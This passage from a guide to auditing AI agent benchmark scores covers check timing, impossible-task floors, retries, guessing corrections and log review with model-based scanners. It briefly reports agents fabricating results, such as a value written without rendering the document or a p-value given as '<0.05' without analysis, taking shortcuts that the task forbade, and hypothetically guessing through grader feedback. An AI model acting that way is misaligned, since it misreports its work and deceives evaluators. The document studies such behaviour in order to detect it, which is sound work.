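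*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) is more lenient. Some models in the study found the right item but never carried out the last step, such as a final click. The paper counts such a run as a success if the agent had also gathered enough information to act, arguing that a missing click isn't a failure of reasoning. But an agent may also stop short of the click because it can't decide whether it has the right item, and this rule could give it the same credit.

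### When each benchmark runs its check

BrowserGym is open-source software that runs several web benchmarks through one interface and makes per-action checking possible for all of them. De Chezelles and colleagues write that it calls a task's validation function after every action. The function returns a reward and a flag for whether the run is over, and BrowserGym's documentation notes that the flag can mark either success or failure. In the sample task from BrowserGym's *Creating a custom task*, the agent earns the full reward by reaching the Wikipedia page on the Eiffel Tower.

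| Benchmark | When the check runs | What can end the run |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena, through BrowserGym | After every action | The check itself |
| MiniWoB | As the agent acts on the page | The page, when the agent completes the exercise |
| WebArena, original design | Once, at the end | The agent's "stop" action, which carries its answer |
| WebArena, through BrowserGym | After every action | The agent, or the check if its code allows it |
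| OSWorld | Once, at the end | The agent or the step limit |

*WorkArena* (2024) tests office tasks on ServiceNow's platform. Its check can query the database, the current page or the chat, and it returns the flag that ends the task. The evaluation software OpenJarvis calls the same validation function only after the agent finishes, according to its *workarena env*. An agent that reaches the right state and then leaves it could therefore pass in WorkArena and fail in OpenJarvis.

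MiniWoB consists of short exercises on simple pages, such as pressing a particular button. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), which tests agent software on an extended version called MiniWoB++, counts a run as a success only if the page itself ended the exercise and gave full reward. A run that uses up its actions first fails. In exercises where a wrong final click also ends the run, this rule works like first-submission scoring.

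*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes WebArena's original design, in which the agent ends a run and submits its answer with a "stop" action, and the grader then inspects the final state. When the same tasks run through BrowserGym, they are checked after every action, and the validation code determines whether an early match ends the run. To find out whether early matches end runs, an evaluator can read that code or search the logs for passing runs in which the agent never declared that it was done. Such a log doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped there, so the evaluator has to run the task again with one check at the end instead of rescoring the log.

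According to Dong and colleagues, OSWorld gives agents tasks on a virtual desktop computer and inspects the final state of the machine and its applications. A single check can still be inaccurate, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section, because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. They report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the score fell by that much only if UI-TARS would otherwise have solved all 13.

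### Tasks that are impossible by design

Some tasks ask for something the site or computer can't do, and the agent passes by declaring the task impossible. An agent that declares every task impossible would score 4.4% on WebArena, where 36 of the 812 tasks are of this kind, and 8.1% on OSWorld, where 30 of 369 are. These scores are much lower than the 38% an agent gets on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, but they matter when evaluating weak agents.

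Suppose two agents each solve 10% of the feasible tasks, but one never declares a task impossible and the other does so whenever it gets stuck. The first scores 9.2% on OSWorld and 9.6% on WebArena, while the second scores 17.3% and 14.0%. Some of that difference may be deserved, since recognizing an impossible task is useful. But the second agent also wrongly declares the other 90% of feasible tasks impossible, and these mistakes don't lower its total score.

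Evaluators can report both the share of feasible tasks the agent solved and the share it wrongly called impossible. They can also require the agent to say why a task is impossible. If status codes in a structured reply distinguish a missing item from a forbidden action, an agent that always gives the same code passes only the tasks that are impossible for that reason.

Retries would remove almost all the penalty for wrongly declaring a task impossible. An agent with two submissions and a reply after each could first declare every task impossible, then start work only when the grader rejected that answer. BrowserGym prevents this by default because it ends the run when the agent reports a task as infeasible.

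Other tasks become impossible by accident. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. They also classed five of 23 failures on AssistantBench, a benchmark of searches on the open web, as broken tasks, because of problems such as dead search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human. An agent that correctly reported that these tasks were impossible would have been marked wrong, because its report didn't match the expected answer.

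### What a retry costs on a live site

De Chezelles and colleagues note that BrowserGym resets WebArena's servers so that one agent's changes don't affect the next, but a real shop has no reset. If an agent orders till rolls for the Derby branch, gets no confirmation and presses "Place order" again, the firm may receive and pay for two deliveries. It also can't take back the first message if it resends one to a customer.

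Whether a retry is safe depends on the error. When an agent tries to click a button hidden behind a menu, BrowserGym returns an error, and the agent can safely try again because the click never took effect. If a page times out after the agent clicks "Place order", however, the order may have gone through, so a careful agent checks the order history before clicking again.

A check of one target field can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. For example, a check that an order for till rolls exists still passes if the agent placed two. If 5% of successful orders time out before the confirmation appears, an agent that always resubmits after a timeout creates a duplicate in 5% of its runs. It scores 100% on the target check and 95% on a check that also counts the orders. WebArena's page check has the same limitation wherever it reads only the elements that should have changed.

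Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend in their checklist that graders inspect unrelated state as well as the target. The grader can compare the whole database before and after the run and fail any run with changes the task didn't require. This catches a duplicate order, a wrongly edited address or a deleted customer. The designer has to exclude harmless changes, such as updated login times and search histories, or the check will fail correct runs.

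Comparing final database states still misses whatever happens outside the database. An email leaves no trace there unless the test site records its outgoing mail. If the agent cancels a duplicate order and the site deletes cancelled orders, the final database shows no duplicate, although the supplier may already have packed the goods. An event log catches both cases if the grader counts the order requests instead of only looking for one that matches.

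Some benchmarks avoid these actions. *Graph2Eval* (2026), which generates web tasks automatically, prohibits tasks that involve payments or private data. This is a sensible precaution on real sites, but it means the scores don't measure whether agents make duplicate payments.

Evaluators' own retries can also change the result. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) retries each failed web task up to ten times to recover from crashes and network errors. If only those errors trigger a retry, the agent's score isn't inflated. If wrong answers also trigger one, an agent that passes 20% of single runs would pass at least one of ten about 89% of the time. AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion software for experiments, relaunches failed runs up to three times, which De Chezelles and colleagues explain by server faults and similar errors.

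The site also needs to be reset before a crashed run is retried. If the agent placed its order just before the browser failed, the next run would otherwise start with the task already done. A check that the order exists would then pass an agent that did nothing, while a check on the number of orders could fail an agent that did the job correctly.

### Measuring luck with random actions

An agent can also reach the right state through a lucky series of actions, and the size of the answer space is hard to work out when each click changes which clicks are possible next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, measured this luck by letting a program play at random. The program must not beat any level within 50,000 random steps, or any level after the introductory one within 1,000,000.

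Even a million steps of random play can miss a fairly likely accidental win. If each try at a level takes 100 steps, the program makes 10,000 tries. If they all fail, the designers can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a win is below about 1 in 3,300. They therefore also mapped each game as a graph, with a node for every state and a link for every action, and used it to calculate, or at least put limits on, the chance that random play wins. They accept a level if that chance is no more than 1 in 10,000. The opening level of one game, ls20, has a chance of exactly 1 in 355, which they allow because introductory levels are meant to be easy.

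These chances apply to a single try, so the number of tries matters. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier preview competition that ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. If a try took 50 steps, a random player would have 1,920 tries. It would beat a level with a 1-in-355 chance per try 99.6% of the time, and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance 17% of the time. An agent that maps the states it has visited does better still because it doesn't repeat failed sequences, so the random player's success rate is a minimum estimate of what luck can achieve.

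The full benchmark gives little credit for long searches. On the official leaderboard, the agent has to stop a level after taking five times as many actions as people need, and its credit is the square of the ratio of the human action count to its own. If people need 10 actions and the agent wins by luck on its fiftieth, it earns (10/50)², or 4%, of that level's credit. The introductory level also counts for only a fifteenth of the score in a five-level game.

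An agent that beat all the introductory levels at human speed, and no others, would score 6.7%. Beating them faster than people do wouldn't raise the score, because each game's score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. An agent therefore has to complete later levels to score above 6.7%. The best model at the March 2026 release scored 0.50%, which alone didn't show that it could get past the introductory levels.

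The same method works on simple web pages. Suppose a MiniWoB exercise shows six buttons and asks for one of them. If a wrong click ends the run, a random clicker passes 17% of the time. If the run continues after a wrong click, a random clicker passes 84% of the time within ten clicks, the limit De Chezelles and colleagues list for MiniWoB. BrowserGym gives every element on a page an identifier, so a random agent can always choose an element that exists. For forms, a useful null agent types words from the instruction, which often contains the text the form needs.

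## Checking a published pass rate for retries and luck

A published pass rate can mix solved tasks with lucky guesses, false passes and answers the agent found only because the grader rejected earlier ones. An auditor can separate these in seven steps: find the submission rules, estimate the pass rate from guessing alone, rescore by first submission, plot passes against submission number, regrade the passing work, rerun a sample of tasks without grader feedback, and read the transcripts of late passes. The first two steps need only the report and the tasks. The others need logs, stored submissions or access to the agent.

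Suppose a report says that an agent passed 62 of 100 tasks. The agent could make up to three submissions per task in one run, and the grader told it whether each was right or wrong. It passed 40 tasks on the first submission. Forty of the 100 tasks have ten plausible answers each, and the agent passed 26 of those. The other 60 are open tasks, whose answers nobody could guess, and the agent passed 36.

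### Finding the rules and the floor

Many reports leave out the submission limit, the grader's replies or the scoring rule, so the auditor has to check the run's settings or infer the rules from the logs. The largest number of submissions in any run shows that the limit was at least that high. If every run stops at its first correct submission, the agent may have been able to tell that a submission was wrong because the run continued, even without a message from the grader. If the rules stay unknown, the auditor can calculate the floor for each plausible limit. In the example, a blind guesser would pass on average 4 of the 40 ten-answer tasks with one submission and 12 with three.

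Checking what the agent submitted also helps. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model refused about 30% of its tasks through the submission tool. A refusal uses up a submission without offering an answer, so such a model's first-submission score would understate what it can do.

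### Correcting for guessing

Suppose the agent truly solves a share *c* of the tasks and guesses on the rest, and each of those tasks passes with probability *g*. The solved tasks add *c* to the pass rate, and the lucky ones add (1 − *c*)*g*:

rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

Subtracting *g* from both sides leaves rate − *g* = *c*(1 − *g*), so

*c* = (rate − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

With three different guesses among ten answers, *g* is 0.3. The agent passed 26 of the 40 ten-answer tasks (0.65), so *c* = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, or 20 solved tasks. Counting from the failures gives the same result. At *g* = 0.3, there are about three lucky passes for every seven failures, so the agent's 14 failures imply about six lucky passes, and 26 − 6 = 20. The open tasks need no correction, so the corrected total is 20 + 36 = 56.

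Here *g* has to be the chance of passing by guessing under the whole submission rule. An auditor who used 0.1, the chance for one guess, would estimate that the agent solved about 24 ten-answer tasks instead of 20.

Several recent benchmarks correct single answers in this way. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, explains that a score of 50% shows some ability if guessing earns 25%, but none if guessing earns 50%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual arts understanding, corrects each question separately because the number of options varies. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *g*/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, so a blind guesser scores zero on average. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical policy, multiplies the chances of guessing each field when an answer has several, so an answer with a yes/no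 field and a choice of four has a guessing floor of 1/8.

Even with the right *g*, the corrected total is an estimate. If the agent solved 20 of the ten-answer tasks and guessed on the other 20, the number of lucky passes would have a standard deviation of about two. Dividing by 0.7 raises that to about three tasks in the corrected total, so the 95% range around 56 is roughly 50 to 62.

### When the correction misleads

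The formula holds only if the agent is equally likely to guess any answer on the tasks it can't solve, but models usually favour some answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) works this out for models that must state an exact count but know only its rough size. Their chance of success is the probability they assign to the true value, however many answers are possible. In the example, if the agent's three favourite answers include the correct one on half of the ten-answer tasks, *g* rises to 0.5, the solved tasks fall from 20 to 12, and the corrected total falls to 48. If they include it 65% of the time, guessing explains all 26 passes. The auditor can't tell from the pass rate which of these is true and has to measure *g*, for instance by giving the model the questions without the environment.

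*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which compares how agents act when they get the same task in different languages, suggests another way to measure luck. It measures how much agreement arises by chance by pairing records of different tasks and scoring how well they agree. An auditor could likewise grade each task's submissions against the answer key of another task with the same options. An agent that favours common answers would often match the wrong key. Unlike the first method, this one does not detect hints in the question itself.

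The correction can also remove too much. An agent that submits nothing when it is stuck has no lucky passes, so all 26 of its passes would be genuine, but the formula would still subtract six. On τ-bench's airline tasks, correcting for the 38% floor that Zhu and colleagues measured turns the GPT-4o agent's 35% pass rate into an impossible −5%.

When some tasks are easier to guess than others, correcting with the average floor can make the result too high or too low. Suppose 20 tasks have a floor of 60% and 20 have a floor of zero, and the agent can solve 20 of the 40 without guessing. If 15 of those 20 are guessable tasks, it passes 23 on average after guessing on the rest, and a correction with the average floor of 30% gives about 16. If 15 are unguessable, it passes 29 on average, and the same correction gives about 24. Correcting each group separately gives 20 in both cases.

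When the floor is close to 100%, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in the floor can change the corrected score a lot. In one comparison in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, the floor was 0.9473, and an error of 0.005 would have moved the corrected score from +0.046 to −0.055. For yes/no tasks with two submissions and a reply after the first, the floor is 100% and the formula would divide by zero. An auditor should leave such tasks out, since everyone can pass them.

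### Rescoring and plotting by submission number

Suppose the logs show when each pass in the example occurred.

| Tasks | Passed on first submission | On second | On third | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with ten plausible answers | 14 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| 60 open | 26 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| All 100 | 40 | 14 | 8 | 38 |

First-submission scoring gives 40 passes. Some of those are also lucky, since a single guess passes a ten-answer task 10% of the time. Applying the correction with *g* = 0.1 leaves about 37.

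Total passes rise with submission number whether the agent is reasoning or guessing, so it is more useful to plot the share of the remaining tasks that pass at each submission. For an agent that solves tasks by working on them, this share usually falls, because the easy tasks pass first. On the open tasks, it falls from 43% (26 of 60) to 21% (7 of 34) and then 11% (3 of 27). For a blind guesser, it rises from 10% to 11% and then 12.5%, because each wrong guess leaves fewer answers to try.

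On the ten-answer tasks, the share is 35% at the first submission, 27% at the second and 26% at the third. That is well above blind guessing, but it doesn't fall after the second submission as it does on the open tasks. An agent that narrowed each question to about four answers and tried them in turn could produce the same figures. Only 19 tasks were left at the third submission, too few to tell whether this happened, but the 12 late passes on ten-answer tasks are the ones to read most closely.

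### Regrading and rerunning

The correction for guessing doesn't remove false passes, so the auditor checks for them by regrading. For the open tasks, the auditor writes new tests for cases the original tests missed and runs them on the 36 passing submissions.

An auditor can also run a fresh test on a short answer if the agent saved the query or script that produced it. In the branch task, the auditor can alter the sales records so that Hull comes first, then rerun the saved query or script. A query that adds up the sales will return Hull, but a script that just prints "Derby" will still print it. If the agent saved neither, the auditor has to rerun the agent on the altered records.

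The rerun without feedback should keep everything else the same, including the limit of three submissions. It should send "saved" after each submission, let the run continue and count the last answer. The sample should come from all 100 tasks, including failures. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, it passes about 50 of the 100, and a rerun of only those 50 under identical rules gives about 25 passes. Sampling only from the passes would therefore make removing feedback look harmful even if it had no effect.

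A single run on 50 random tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so it would reveal only a large effect. Running the same tasks several times under both reply rules narrows the margin and shows which passes recur. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser has about a one in ten million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten. Repetition doesn't remove passes that come from a fixed answering pattern, such as always choosing the same option.

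### Signs of blind search in a log

The example has 22 late passes, few enough for the auditor to read in full. Larger evaluations require sampling. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest including both passes and failures, runs close to a limit, successes after suspiciously few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. They also note that reading the five turns before and after a key moment can be more informative than reading the whole transcript. For a late pass, the key moments are the rejected submissions.

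| What to look at | Reasoned revision | Blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Change between submissions | The agent corrects a step, and the answer changes as a result | The agent changes the answer and leaves the work as it was |
| New evidence | A query, test or calculation leads to the new answer | The next answer follows at once, or after the same failed command |
| Near-duplicates | Rare | The same answer comes back in other words |
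| Order of answers | Depends on what the agent found | Alphabetical, numerical or most common first |
| First appearance of the final answer | After a step that could produce it | Before any such step, or after that step failed |

A program can check some of these signs. McFadyen and colleagues looked for stretches in which an agent submitted repeatedly without running a command or program in between. When a stretch had at least three submissions, they used a language model to judge whether all of them meant the same thing. They relaxed the rule for FrontierMath, where an agent may run calculations between submissions and still return to the same answer. Their agents had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the lack of other steps there is not evidence of anything, and the auditor has to read the model's reasoning, if the log includes it.

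Near-duplicate submissions are sometimes a sign of a bad grader. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, and Mohl and colleagues found that it rejected "light blue" for a line whose stored color was "blue". It also didn't specify how many digits a number needed. An agent that resubmits the same figure with fewer decimals may have solved the task on its first submission, and the auditor should count it as a first-submission success.

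The last row of the table is often the most informative. In *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025) describes DeepSeek V3 failing to render the document that should have produced the result, then writing a value directly into its reply. Mohl and colleagues found models that reported a p-value as "<0.05", a common threshold in scientific papers, without completing the analysis.

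An early answer isn't always a guess, though. Milner and colleagues found that most of the flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning weren't guesses.

Sometimes an agent gets the answer from an unintended source. In one CORE-Bench run, GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and read the labels off the resulting plot. Instead, it opened the plotting script and found the labels in the code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that whether reading a file or using feedback is valid depends on the benchmark's specification. The auditor therefore needs to check the log against the task's instructions. Here the instructions required running the scripts, so the pass doesn't show that the agent could reproduce the result.

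### How far to trust automated readers

A large evaluation produces more text than people can read, so auditors increasingly use language models as scanners to search the logs. Mohl and colleagues tested these scanners on four kinds of benchmark flaw, including tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. They wrote instructions for each flaw, ran the scanners with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with human grades.

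The GPT-5.4 scanner for guessing found 93% of the transcripts that people had marked as guessing and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. With the same instructions, Sonnet 4.6 found only 44% and wrongly flagged 6%. These figures are uncertain because people checked only 79 transcripts. The 95% range for Sonnet's 44% runs from 29% to 64%. For tool failures, Sonnet's labels were almost unrelated to the human labels.

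The results may also overstate how well the scanners perform. The human graders could see the scanners' output while grading the test transcripts, and people who read a scanner's explanation first may be more inclined to agree with it. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the output from graders.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the flaw is. The published figures imply that about six in ten of GPT-5.4's guessing flags were right, in a sample where about a fifth of the transcripts had the flaw. If only 2% had it, about one in eight of the same scanner's flags would be right. On Terminal-Bench, Mohl and colleagues found that nearly all the guessing flags they reviewed were mistakes. One exception was a task asking for a program that outputs a single digit, which a fixed reply would pass 10% of the time.

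A lack of flags is weak evidence too. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more takes about 120 transcripts without a flag if the scanner finds half of all cases, or about 75 if human readers find 80%. These scanners look for tasks that allow guessing, so an auditor who wants to know whether a particular agent guessed has to write new instructions and test them against human readings.

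Simple keyword searches aren't enough to interpret agent logs. Dubois and colleagues searched capture-the-flag logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find refusals, and missed many because models phrase refusals in different ways. But a program can count submissions, measure the time between them and list the commands in between without judgment. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agent logs, separates such structural checks from those that call a language model, and marks uncertain classifications of sub-agents for human review. For a retry audit, a program can first find every run with a late pass and no work between submissions. A language model can then compare the answers and cite the lines it relied on, and a person can check its flags and a sample of unflagged runs.

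Newer models may read logs more accurately than the two that Mohl and colleagues tested. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the scanner again whenever its model changes, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

### What 62, 56 and 40 mean

The agent passes 62 tasks when an external checker can recognise a correct answer and let it try up to three times. This is the right figure for a user who has such a checker, as long as it catches the same mistakes as the grader.

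The figure of 56 is an estimate of how many tasks the agent solved by working on them, including with prompting from the grader's "wrong" replies. It doesn't show which six passes were lucky, and it would drop to 48 under the assumption of the informed guesser described earlier. Any false passes that regrading finds among the 36 open tasks would also be subtracted from this total.

A user who accepts the agent's first answer to each task gets 40 correct answers, about three of them probably lucky. After correction for guessing, the agent solved about 37 tasks on its first submission and about 56 by its third. It solved the additional 19 only after the grader had rejected an answer, so a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones wouldn't get them. Some first submissions may also have been probes, and only a separate run with a single submission per task would rule that out.

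### What a report should state

Few published results include enough information for this audit. McFadyen and colleagues found that 56% of their 61 sources didn't report how many runs each task received, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no cost limit. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has clearer rules, which set one submission per run, five runs per task and a fixed time limit for each task.

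*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers on this kind of disclosure. AgentBench did best among the agent benchmarks it audited, but got only half credit for describing its test setup, even though it listed turn limits, and no credit for cost. Dong and colleagues add that a score means little unless readers know what software surrounded the model. They ask benchmarks to pin and disclose the software versions and to publish the agent's actions, tool outputs and timestamps.

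For an evaluation that allows retries, a report should state:

- the number of submissions allowed per run, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost
- the grader's exact reply after each submission, and whether a correct one ends the run
- which submission counts, how many runs each task received and how the runs were combined
- the chance floor for each group of tasks, with the score of a null agent under the same rules
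- the number of passes at each submission
- where to find the logs, including every submission and reply.

In the example, most of this fits in four sentences: "The agent passed 62 of 100 tasks in one run per task. It could submit up to three answers per task, was told whether each was right or wrong, and passed if any was right. Forty passes came on the first submission, 14 on the second and 8 on the third. A blind guesser would pass 12 tasks on average under the same rules, all among the 40 with ten plausible answers."
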